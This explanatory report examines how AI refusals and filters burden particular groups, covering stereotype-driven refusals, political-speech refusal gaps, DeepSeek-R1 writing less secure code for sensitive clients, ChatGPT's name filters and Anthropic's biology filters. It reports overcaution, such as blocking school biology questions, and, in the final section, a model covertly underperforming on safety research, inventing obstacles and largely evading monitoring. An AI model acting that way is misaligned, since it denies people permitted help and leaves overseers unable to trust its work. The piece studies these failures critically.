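A group benefits when models refuse to abuse it. But refusal training can teach a model to react to the group's name rather than to the abuse, and such a model will also refuse harmless requests about the group, many of them from its members. A Jewish user might be better protected from antisemitic jokes but less able to get help with a bar mitzvah speech. Khorramrouz and Levy used only harmful prompts, so their results can't show whether the models that protect a group also refuse harmless requests about it.

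An early test suggested that refusals could seriously disadvantage some groups even when the prompts are harmless. In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*, Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues (2024) asked three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 to complete sentences about a named person. They based the sentences on known stereotypes but left out anything offensive. Given "John got into the plane to", the model completed the sentence with a trip to Hawaii. When the name was Mohammed, it refused, and its output included the explanation that it should not refer to harmful or violent acts.

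Across 1,792 such prompts, each sent three times, the small, medium and large models refused 22%, 27% and 40% of the time for Muslim names, compared with 2%, 4% and 26% for white American names. These figures exclude what Chehbouni and colleagues call harmful refusals, in which the explanation insulted the person, as it did for Mohammed. The older Llama 1 never refused, but 6% of its answers were openly harmful. Safety training had replaced most of the insults with refusals, but some of these conveyed the same stereotype more politely, and an automatic toxicity checker flagged none of them.

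The gap is too large to dismiss, but its exact size means little because the researchers chose sentences likely to evoke stereotypes and used only a few names per group. Refusal rates also varied between names in the same group, with Llama 2 refusing more often for Mohammed and Fatima than for Jafar and Shaheen.

Later Llama models refuse far fewer ordinary prompts about people. On a set of harmless prompts drawn from Wikipedia, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* reports false refusal rates of 8.9% for Llama 2 7B, 2.8% for Llama 3 8B, 0.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.01% for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. Refusal rates were higher for short, informal statements about minorities. Llama 3.1 8B refused to engage with 8.6% of the harmless ones overall, but with 16.3% of those about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos. When one user said they were proud to be Jewish, Llama 3 8B warned that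 it could not produce anything discriminatory.

The figures for each group come from different sentences, so part of the gap may reflect the content of the sentences. Wang and Song found that most of a similar gap in hate-speech labelling disappeared when they compared identical sentences. Refusal rates also varied more by model than by group. Llama 3 8B refused 17.1% of the harmless informal statements, while a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model refused 0.6% of the same statements.

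Models that refused more harmless prompts did not reliably give fewer harmful answers. Across the 21 models in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). On one benchmark, the Indian model Airavata refused 41% of harmless prompts and still gave harmful answers to 12% of toxic ones, while both rates were below 1% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Loosening a particular filter may still let more abuse through, but the comparison shows that a model can limit harmful answers without refusing many harmless prompts.

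The same paper's figures give little support to its conclusion that models protect disabled people especially badly. Airavata produced harmful content most often when the target was people with mental disabilities, for 9.0% of toxic prompts, but no other model clearly shared that pattern. One small DeepSeek model had its lowest rate for mental disability, at 0.05%, and its highest for Jewish people, at 0.59%.

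### Cleaning up abuse, and moderating it

A forum moderator might ask a chatbot to rewrite an insulting post without the insult. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, tested nine models on this task using three English datasets. The false refusal rate ranged from 2.7% to 32.5%, depending on the model and the dataset. Those figures include replies that did the rewrite but added moral advice, so they overstate how often a moderator would get no rewrite.

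To compare subjects, Im and colleagues divided each subject's share of the false refusals by its share of all the texts. The ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology, but only 0.81 for gender and sex. A ratio of 1.49 means that if 10% of the hateful posts concerned religion, about 15% of the false refusals did. The models also refused posts more often when they were more toxic, and posts about different subjects differed in other ways too. In these datasets, attacks on religions may have been more toxic than attacks on women. The ratios show which subjects a moderator would have trouble with, but they don't prove that the subject caused the refusal.

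The ranking varied by language. Political ideology had the highest ratio, or one close to it, in French, Spanish and Chinese, while in German the models were most sensitive to race and ethnicity. The hateful posts came from a different dataset in each language, so the cause could be the posts, the language or both.

Separate moderation software can add its own errors. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024) measures how often moderation services wrongly filter text related to different identity groups, a problem it calls speech suppression. It tests longer pieces of writing as well as the short comments used in earlier studies, because these services now also filter AI-generated stories and scripts.

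A moderation filter can both miss hateful messages and block harmless ones. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) sent more than 107,000 comments through AutoMod, the moderation tool of the streaming site Twitch. On some datasets, AutoMod let through up to 94% of the hateful messages. When the researchers added slurs to such messages, it removed all of them. It also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless examples that used sensitive words to teach or to empower. Because AutoMod was reacting to vocabulary, it was more likely to block a group member's use of a reclaimed slur than a hateful message without slurs.

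Moderation systems also differ in which groups they protect. *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*, from the Annenberg School for Communication, describes how Fasching and Lelkes compared seven systems on 1.3 million sentences. The systems were more consistent with each other on statements about sexual orientation, race and gender than on statements about groups defined by education or class, and their classifications of statements about Christians varied widely. A company that adds one of these systems to its chatbot therefore also adopts that system's standards for which groups to protect, perhaps without having thought about them.

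### Criticism of governments that punish their critics

The Oversight Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post. Its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The researchers chose five restrictive jurisdictions (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), which actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities, and five permissive ones (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States), which have no such laws or rarely enforce them. In each, they picked four targets: a named leader, a high office, a governing institution and the government in general.

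They then sent seven requests about each target, five times per model. Two asked for criticism (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick). Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether the user should support the leader, and two asked for a justification or satire involving violence. After technical failures, 13,524 replies remained.

The models refused 14% of requests for flyers and limericks about permissive jurisdictions and 34% of those about restrictive ones. For the other requests, refusal rates were nearly the same for both kinds of jurisdiction. The models refused 41% of opinion questions about each kind. They refused 94% of requests involving violence for permissive jurisdictions and 92% for restrictive ones.

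The averages conceal large differences between models. The table gives refusal rates for flyers and limericks from eight of the ten.

| Model | Permissive jurisdictions | Restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
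| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Google's two models are from the same generation but behaved very differently, so the task itself doesn't force a model to treat the two kinds of country unequally. The gap also isn't limited to Chinese developers' models, since an American model has the largest one in the table.

Models often justified their refusals with rules they did not follow in other cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four of five requests for a flyer against President Erdoğan of Turkey, once explaining that its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country." Yet it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, while refusing every flyer against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince and the king of Thailand. Gemini 3 Pro also claimed at times that it did not criticise specific world leaders, but it wrote every flyer against Erdoğan and the leaders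 of the five permissive jurisdictions. On Thailand, it sometimes cited the country's law against insulting the king.

As the Oversight Board stresses, a model's explanation of its own behaviour is poor evidence of why it behaved that way, but the explanation can still mislead users. Someone told that a chatbot never writes flyers against politicians has no reason to suspect that it would have written one against a different politician.

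The opinion questions showed no gap in refusals, but the answers differed. Models that gave an opinion were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments, but also more likely to advise against protesting restrictive ones. Often they were warning about danger, not praising the regime. Of the 232 replies that advised against protesting a restrictive government, 57% mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12% of the 145 about permissive governments. By contrast, all 60 of DeepSeek-V3.2's answers about China's leaders and institutions were favourable.

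### Who loses when a ruler is hard to criticise

When a model refuses to criticise a government, it benefits that government and disadvantages the person asking. A Thai exile in Brisbane has more reason to criticise the Thai king than her neighbours do, so a filter that applies the same rule to everyone will refuse her more often. Refusal rates could therefore differ by users' nationality or ethnicity, although the study did not measure who sends such requests.

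The study supports a narrower claim than its example of a demonstrator in Brisbane suggests. The flyer prompt began by placing the protest in the country concerned, as in "There is a protest in Thailand". Although the researchers connected from Australia, the prompt could reasonably be read as coming from someone in Thailand who might go to prison for handing out the flyer. A request that mentioned a protest in Brisbane against the Thai government would have distinguished refusals that protect the user from refusals that defer to Thai law. The limerick requests were less ambiguous in this way, and models refused them less often than flyer requests, but the headline figures combine the two.

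The Oversight Board estimates that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive jurisdictions as for permissive ones, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 27. With only ten jurisdictions, the effect of speech laws is hard to separate from other differences between the countries. Taiwan does not fit the legal explanation, because it protects political speech yet had the fifth-highest refusal rate, above one of the restrictive jurisdictions. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% of the requests for criticism of Taiwan's authorities, compared with 47.5% for the other permissive jurisdictions. The models may be responding to how contentious a place is in their training data, whether because of censorship laws or for other reasons.

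The test covered the models without the extra content filters that Google and Microsoft supply, and all the prompts were in English. The results do not show what a user of the ChatGPT or Claude app would get. The newest version tested was a February 2026 release of GPT-5.2. Meta funds the Board through an independent trust, which is a possible conflict of interest, but Meta had no role in the research and its model did not do well.

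Nicolas Suzor, a Board member who worked on the study, says in *An Export We Don't Want* that the team does not know what causes the gap, and that inadequate checks by developers, rather than deliberate censorship, could explain much of it. Training data are one plausible cause. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) describes separate research in which ChatGPT answered in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but in Chinese that the answer depends on the definition. The researchers attributed such differences to text that governments had influenced, but found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots. Tang's employer, the Associated Press, asked several AI companies about the Board's study and received no immediate replies.

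### Worse code for groups that Beijing dislikes

A model can disadvantage a group without refusing anything. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes how the American security firm tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. The researchers gave it 50 programming tasks and varied one irrelevant detail, the client the code was for. Some clients were ordinary, such as a financial institution. Others were linked to a subject that China's government considers sensitive, for example by being based in Tibet or run by Uyghurs. The researchers ran each task five times with each of 121 such variations.

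When the prompt mentioned no client, 19% of the programs had serious security flaws, compared with 27.2% when the program was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. In a follow-up, the researchers asked for a complete web application and included several politically sensitive details about Uyghurs. DeepSeek-R1 built a working site with a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but anyone could open that page without logging in. Repeated attempts always contained severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords insecurely. A site for a football fan club also had some flaws, but they were much milder.

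A count of refusals would treat these insecure programs as successes. After a refusal, clients at least know to look elsewhere, but they may not notice that they were given worse code, intentionally or not, until someone breaks in.

DeepSeek-R1 also openly refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, while Western models almost always complied. It sometimes planned the program in detail in its visible reasoning, then refused in one line. CrowdStrike ran the model without DeepSeek's app or any outside filter, so the refusals must have come from the model itself.

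The evidence for insecure code is weaker than the evidence for refusals. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked an especially striking case, since it gave a percentage for the Tibetan control system but not for Tibet, Taiwan or Hong Kong in general. The arithmetic supports this. CrowdStrike ran 50 tasks five times each, producing 250 programs per variation, and 68 of the programs for the Tibetan system were flawed. If the 19% baseline also rests on 250 programs, about 48 of those were flawed. A gap that large would occur by chance in roughly one of every 30 comparisons, and the researchers had about 120 to choose from. CrowdStrike does say that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet each made the code significantly less secure, which would be better evidence if it had published the rates.

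CrowdStrike suggests that training DeepSeek-R1 to follow the Communist Party's line may have taught it to associate these groups with bad things in general, and that this association then affected unrelated tasks. It thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to sabotage anyone's code. The experiment could have tested CrowdStrike's suggestion, because several of the 121 variations described clients run by the Islamic State. Political training would be the likelier explanation if the model wrote poor code only for Beijing's opponents. If its code for the Islamic State clients was equally poor, the cause might be a general tendency to write worse code for any group it has learned to associate with bad things.

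## What happens when a filter blocks a person's name?

The uneven refusals about political leaders can be seen only across many requests, but a block on a name can work every time. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not say "David Mayer". The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) reports that when users asked who he was, ChatGPT began to answer, then deleted its text and displayed "I'm unable to produce a response". 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* adds that the chat ended if a user typed the name anywhere in a prompt, even mid-conversation. Users soon found five more names that had the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

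### A filter outside the model

The block was in the ChatGPT app, not in the model. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reports that the names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API or in its test site for developers. Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, describes trying his own name in an essay in the Berkman Klein Center's *Possibilities & Perils* (2025). ChatGPT discussed him normally if it included his middle initial or replaced his name with the word "banana". Otherwise, it stopped sometimes before the name and sometimes a couple of syllables into it, as one would expect if a separate program were checking the text while the model kept writing.

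The filter matched the text of the name, regardless of whom it referred to. A Chechen militant, Akhmed Chatayev, is said to have used "David Mayer" as an alias. In the discussion thread *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer*, a user reports that ChatGPT discussed Chatayev under his real name and failed only when asked for his aliases. 404 Media also got the error by asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left. That prompt didn't contain the name, so the filter must have been checking the answers.

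### Why these six names

OpenAI first said that ChatGPT sometimes withholds information about people to protect their privacy. It then said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it lifted that block within days. According to Zittrain's essay, OpenAI told him that it blocked a tiny number of names, either because of privacy requests or because ChatGPT kept inventing things about the person. The filter was a patch from early 2023 that OpenAI had hardly changed since.

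Hood's case is the best documented. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely listed Hood, an Australian mayor, among those found guilty in a bribery case. He had worked at the company involved and, his lawyers told the press, had reported the bribes himself (Fortune, 2023). He threatened to sue, and Ars Technica reports that OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements within his 28-day deadline. About a month after the threat, a reader of the blog Techdirt noticed that ChatGPT stopped working when his name came up, according to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*.

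Turley, an American law professor, was most likely blocked because ChatGPT had accused him of sexual harassment, citing a newspaper article that didn't exist. He complained in public, but he told 404 Media that he had never sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him. Scorza, an Italian data protection official, had published his request that OpenAI stop using his personal information, so his block was probably a response to European privacy law.

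Zittrain had not complained, contrary to the popular theory that everyone on the list had. OpenAI told him that it had spot-checked a few professors' names around 2023, and that the checker had seen fabrications about him. Suing did not guarantee a block. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023, but ChatGPT handled his name normally when Ars Technica tested it.

The other two names remain unexplained. Techdirt suggests that David Faber might have made a privacy request, but has no evidence. Many people guessed that "David Mayer" meant David Mayer de Rothschild, of the banking family. He denied asking for any removal, and ChatGPT would discuss "David de Rothschild". Another candidate was a theatre historian who died in 2023. Official agencies had once confused him with Chatayev because of the alias. If OpenAI's account of a mistaken flag is right, the block may not have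 been meant for any particular David Mayer.

It is unclear whether any major assistant still blocks names in 2026. The latest dated test is from April 2025, when MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, found that ChatGPT still would not identify Turley. OpenAI had told Zittrain that it planned a more refined tool. Testing a particular name alongside control names would show whether an assistant still blocks it.

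### Why a developer would block a name

A chatbot that falsely accuses someone of a crime can expose its developer to a claim for *defamation*, the publication of a false statement that damages someone's reputation. Binns and Edwards (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, explain that a complaint increases this risk. In 2009 an English judge held that Google was not the publisher of defamatory snippets in its search results, because software produced them with no human review. But the Court of Appeal later held that Google could become a publisher of a libel on a blog it hosted once someone had told it about the libel. If courts treat chatbots similarly, a developer that has received a complaint is in a worse position each time its chatbot repeats the accusation. A name filter stops the repetition at once and costs almost nothing to build.

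The laws that protect websites from liability for their users' posts are unlikely to help, because the chatbot writes the false statement itself. Even so, none of the best-known American suits has ended in a judgment against an AI company:

- *Walters v. OpenAI*: ChatGPT told a journalist that Walters had embezzled money. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT had warned about errors and the journalist had not believed the claim.
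- *Battle v. Microsoft*: an aerospace expert sued after Microsoft's Bing confused him with a convicted terrorist of almost the same name. A federal court sent the dispute to private arbitration in 2024.
- *Starbuck v. Meta*: Meta's chatbot falsely said that the conservative activist Robby Starbuck took part in the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. He dropped the case after a settlement in 2025.
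- *Starbuck v. Google*: Starbuck says that Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, falsely accused him of sexual assault and offered arguments for executing him. On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge let the case go ahead.

The Delaware judge decided only that Starbuck's allegations would be enough to support his defamation claim if he proved them. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that the judge called the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law" but relied on ordinary precedents at this stage. Developers now have less reason to expect judges to dismiss such claims early, which makes it more tempting to quickly block a person's name.

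European law gives companies another reason to block names. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand that a company correct inaccurate data about them and, in some circumstances, erase it. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems complained to a regulator because ChatGPT gave a false date of birth for him. Fortune (2024) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told him it could not prevent this. Another campaigner, Alexander Hanff, found that ChatGPT was telling people he was dead. He says OpenAI responded by putting a filter on his name. Hanff replied that this wasn't erasure and demanded that OpenAI delete GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

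Whether a filter satisfies the law depends partly on whether the model itself contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that language models do not store personal data, only fragments of words and the statistical patterns that connect them. If so, there is nothing in the model to erase, and the dispute is only about what the chatbot writes. Binns and Edwards reply that the patterns themselves contain facts about people, and that researchers have located some of these facts in specific parts of a model. On that view, a name filter hides the data without erasing or correcting it.

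Search engines such as Google can stop a page from appearing in searches for the complainant's name, while pages about other people with that name still appear. A chatbot has no list of pages to edit, and filtering the whole name is a crude substitute because it also affects everyone else who has that name.

### What the block costs

The person the filter is meant to protect may not want it. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) complains that an algorithm can make someone disappear "with little recourse or response". The block can also distort answers about other subjects. When Zittrain asked who had founded the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, ChatGPT named two of his colleagues and left him out. It failed only when he pressed it. This was in effect a silent downgrade, because a user who did not know the answer would have had no reason to doubt the shorter list.

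A name filter harms other people who share the name more than the person it is meant to protect, because it restricts them without protecting them. It affects them both when someone asks about them and when they make requests that include their own name. The filter also harms people with other names. Ars Technica points out that a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list.

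Others can exploit the filter too. The prompt engineer Riley Goodside hid "David Mayer" in faint lettering in a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it read the picture. A website owner could add a blocked name to a page to keep ChatGPT from processing the page.

### Why some groups share names more often

The number of bystanders depends on how concentrated names are in a population. In South Korea's 2015 census, 21.5% of people had the surname Kim, 14.7% Lee and 8.4% Park. In the US Census Bureau's 2010 figures, the most common surname, Smith, belonged to only 0.83% of people. Two South Koreans chosen at random have at least about a 7.5% chance of sharing a surname (0.215² + 0.147² + 0.084²). For two Americans, the chance is at most 0.83%, because no surname has a larger share.

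Filters usually match full names, so first names matter as well. Suppose 1% of the people with each American surname are called David. The 2010 figures include about 2.44 million Smiths and 438,000 Nguyens, so there would be about 24,400 David Smiths and 4,400 David Nguyens. Blocking "David Smith" would affect more people, but only about one American in 12,000. Nearly all the Nguyens are of Vietnamese origin, and there were about 1.7 million Vietnamese Americans, so blocking "David Nguyen" would affect roughly one in 400 of them. A rule meant for one David Nguyen would therefore affect Vietnamese Americans at about 30 times the rate at which the Smith rule would affect Americans in general.

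Spelling can make this worse. Vietnamese names that differ only in their accents become identical when someone types them without accents, and different Chinese names can have the same spelling in Latin letters. A filter that compares plain letters will then treat people whose names differ in their own language as namesakes.

One in 400 is still only 0.25%, and the six names from 2024 would hardly affect Vietnamese or Korean users. The burden on a group becomes substantial only if the list grows and includes common names from that group. The list could grow quickly if developers answered privacy requests with name filters. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) reports that Google receives about 47,000 requests a month to remove web addresses from its results, 84% of them from private individuals. One person may ask about several addresses, but even a small fraction of these requests would produce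 a list of thousands of names.

### TransUnion and the terrorist list

The closest American precedent for harm to namesakes is *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California. TransUnion sent the dealer a credit report with a warning that his name matched one on a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other people Americans may not do business with. The dealer refused to sell to him, and his wife bought the car instead. TransUnion's software had compared only first and last names, not dates of birth.

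Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to make their reports accurate. A jury awarded the group more than $60 million, which an appeals court cut to about $40 million. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that only 1,853 of them could sue over the inaccurate alerts, because TransUnion had sent only those people's reports to businesses. It compared the other 6,332 people's alerts to a defamatory letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer. The dissenters thought that breaking a legal duty TransUnion owed to each person was enough of an injury to let them sue.

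Courts could draw a similar line among people whose names a chatbot blocks. A man who loses a job opportunity because ChatGPT wouldn't process his application has suffered a concrete harm, whereas a namesake who has never used ChatGPT is more like the 6,332. But two differences limit how much the case helps claimants. TransUnion's alert suggested to a car dealer that Ramirez might be a terrorist, while ChatGPT's error message makes no accusation. The Act also regulates credit reports, not a chatbot's refusal to proofread a CV. The case is a precedent for treating a careless name match as a real injury, but Ramirez did not argue that the matching was discriminatory, and the Court did not consider whether it affected some ethnic groups more than others.

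### Narrower remedies

The simplest improvement would be to apply the filter only when the chatbot makes its own claims about a person. A question such as "Who is David Mayer?" could still trigger it, but a request to proofread David Mayer's CV would not. This would remove most of the harm to people who share a blocked name when they use the chatbot themselves. The developer would need software to distinguish the two kinds of request, and some users would disguise one as the other. That risk seems tolerable, because a user who asks a chatbot to proofread a libel has already written it.

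A filter could also block a single false claim. Hood reportedly obtained this on paper, but in practice ChatGPT stopped at his name. Blocking only the claim is harder, because a rule that blocked "Brian Hood" near the word "bribery" would also suppress the true statement that he exposed the bribery. The software has to identify who did what to whom, in any wording, so the developer would have to run another model on the answers and accept that it will sometimes be wrong.

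Telling namesakes apart would help people who share a name with the complainant. The chatbot could ask which David Mayer the user means, or the filter could look for an employer or a town as well as a name. Binns told The Wall Street Journal that developers need ways to make shared names unique. This would reduce the complainant's privacy, because the developer would have to store more facts about someone who asked it to use fewer. People with common names would have to provide the most. When the text contains no other details, the filter could still block a stranger's name or let the chatbot repeat a false claim about the complainant.

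Other remedies steer the model without changing it. A developer can add hidden instructions not to discuss certain people, but Binns and Edwards warn that these can fail and can also suppress useful information. Zittrain notes that users sometimes extract such instructions, which could expose the names of people who wanted privacy. A chatbot can instead look up trusted sources before it answers. It then makes up less, but the sources can be wrong, the model can misread them, and a search for a common name may return results about several people.

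Changing the model itself is a more fundamental fix than filtering, but it takes more resources. Researchers can edit a fact by adjusting the parts of the network that produce it, so that the model gives the new answer however the question is worded. Binns and Edwards report that one method can insert tens of thousands of facts, but that edits may make the model worse at other things. An edit tied to a common name might also change what the model says about other people who share it. *Unlearning* methods try to remove the influence of particular training documents. In the experiments that Binns and Edwards review, even with the best methods, most of the loss in the model's general performance occurred over the first 0.8 million documents removed.

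Unlearning takes the least work when a person appears in only a few documents, so it suits an obscure person better than a celebrity. Retraining without the data would be the most thorough remedy, but the electricity alone can cost several million dollars, according to *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025). The paper also argues that developers would have to redesign how they build existing systems to add the available unlearning methods.

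Binns and Edwards propose matching the remedy to the severity of the harm. A wrong date of birth would not justify retraining a model or blocking everyone with the same name. A false accusation of child abuse might justify an immediate block on the name while the developer prepares a narrower fix, but the block should have an expiry date. OpenAI's patch dates from early 2023, and Turley's name still stopped ChatGPT two years later.

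## Who is shut out when a whole field of knowledge is filtered?

The name filter of 2024 affected a few people and those who shared their names. In June 2026, Anthropic released a model with filters on whole fields of knowledge. These filters affected anyone who worked in those fields, studied them or had a medical question.

### Blocked questions about giraffes

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 launched on 9 June. They are the same model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The public got Fable 5, which redirected certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers) to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

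According to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic said this left more than 95% of sessions unaffected. But if 2% of sessions are about biology and a filter interrupts all of them, 98% are still unaffected.

Anthropic later said it had intentionally blocked almost all biology queries at launch. An independent test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, found the same. It gave Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 120 multiple-choice questions, the first 15 from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a standard set of exam questions for AI models. Opus 4.8 answered all 120, while the filter on Fable 5 blocked 43.

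| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes, and another asked which of three senses depends on chemicals. The overall block rate of 36% means little because it depends on which subjects the tester chose. The high-school biology result is solid despite the small sample, since 15 blocks out of 15 would be very unlikely if the true rate were below about 78%. The main finding, that the filter blocked school biology more often than virology, is weaker because a difference that large could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

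The test ran through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, where a blocked question produced an error message instead of an answer from Opus. In a product that switches automatically to a weaker model, a pupil would have got that model's answer, which would probably have been just as good for a question about giraffes.

### Why Anthropic blocked almost everything

Anthropic's tests indicated that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and could give an attacker abilities not available elsewhere. Harmful and useful work also look alike. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A state weapons programme could present its requests as research of this kind.

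These reasons support caution about virology, but they don't explain why a filter should stop a question about giraffes. Anthropic's explanation is that a classifier that is both precise and hard to get around takes time to build, and waiting for one would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. Biologists and patients could still use Opus 4.8, so they were no worse off in absolute terms, but they were worse off relative to everyone else. That matters more to a scientist competing for grants than to a patient reading a blood test.

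Biologists' objections are easiest to find in complaints about OpenAI's similar filter. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a virologist in Taiwan says the filter blocked a question about whether the acidity inside a cell changes while an enterovirus multiplies. Another user could not get a finished manuscript spell-checked. The user who started the thread had left OpenAI's Codex running overnight before a deadline and found it had stopped with a warning. These users accept that some biology is dangerous, but say the filter can't distinguish it from ordinary research.

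### What the August update changed

On 7 August Anthropic announced a narrower filter, based on rules that described harmless uses in more detail. In the company's tests, the new filter sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Users could now expect Fable 5 to help with lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, and health professionals would get more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

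An 85% cut in fallbacks can fail to help the people most affected by them. Suppose that, of every 100 fallbacks before the update, 90 came from everyday questions and 10 from professional research. If the update removed 85 of the everyday ones and none of the others, it would help many people, but researchers would still face the same 10 fallbacks, and their share of the total would rise from 10% to 67%.

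The figure's scope is also unclear. In August Anthropic applied it to biology-related fallbacks in general, but in September Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Neither version gives the share of harmless requests that the filter still stops.

How much a user loses in a fallback depends on the gap in ability between the two models. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* explains that Opus 5 answers biology questions itself because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in that field. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Opus 5 scored 29.0% and Fable 5 scored 24.7%, so a biologist sent to Opus 5 in August may have lost little. Fable 5.1, released in September, scored 52.6%, which made the fallback a much worse substitute, at least for work like that in the test. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* confirms that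 the current version's filters still send many biology and cybersecurity queries to Opus models.

### Hidden limits on AI research

Users could see Fable 5's fallbacks for biology and cybersecurity, but the model also had a restriction that was hidden from them. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card described it. When the system detected a request about developing frontier AI models, such as building the infrastructure to train one, it deliberately weakened the answer without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

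Anthropic hid the limit for practical reasons. Willison (2026) quotes the company in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* as saying, "Visible safeguards can be probed". A user who sees a block can reword the request until it gets through, so a visible filter has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden filter can be narrower, and Anthropic could release it quickly with very few false positives. The company also wanted to avoid helping the developers most willing to break its terms.

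Critics objected within hours of the launch. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, said it was appalling to lose access in such an underhand way to the best models for his work. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. By 10 June Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the limit visible. It would openly switch flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and give API customers a reason for each refusal. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

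Anthropic warned that making the limit visible might lead to more false positives while it refined the classifiers. A visible limit is probably still better for users, because someone who unknowingly gets bad advice about training a model may conclude that their own idea was wrong. Silently weakening answers also makes the model harder to study, because outside researchers can't tell a deliberately weakened answer from the model's best.

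### Less help for safety research

OpenAI found that one of its models silently did worse work on safety research without being told to. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November 2026, compared matched coding tasks framed either as safety research or as capabilities research, which aims to make models more powerful. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference. OpenAI's staff had seen Astra abandon working solutions and make up obstacles, which the company's monitoring mostly failed to detect.

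The test resembles a paired test, but it changes the purpose of the work instead of the requester's identity. Safety researchers got more than a third less done, and the model did not say it was holding back. The poorer work was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Safety researchers often have to produce the behaviour they want to prevent, for example by training a model to evade its monitors, which looks sinister out of context. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. It found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, but it did not find out exactly why.

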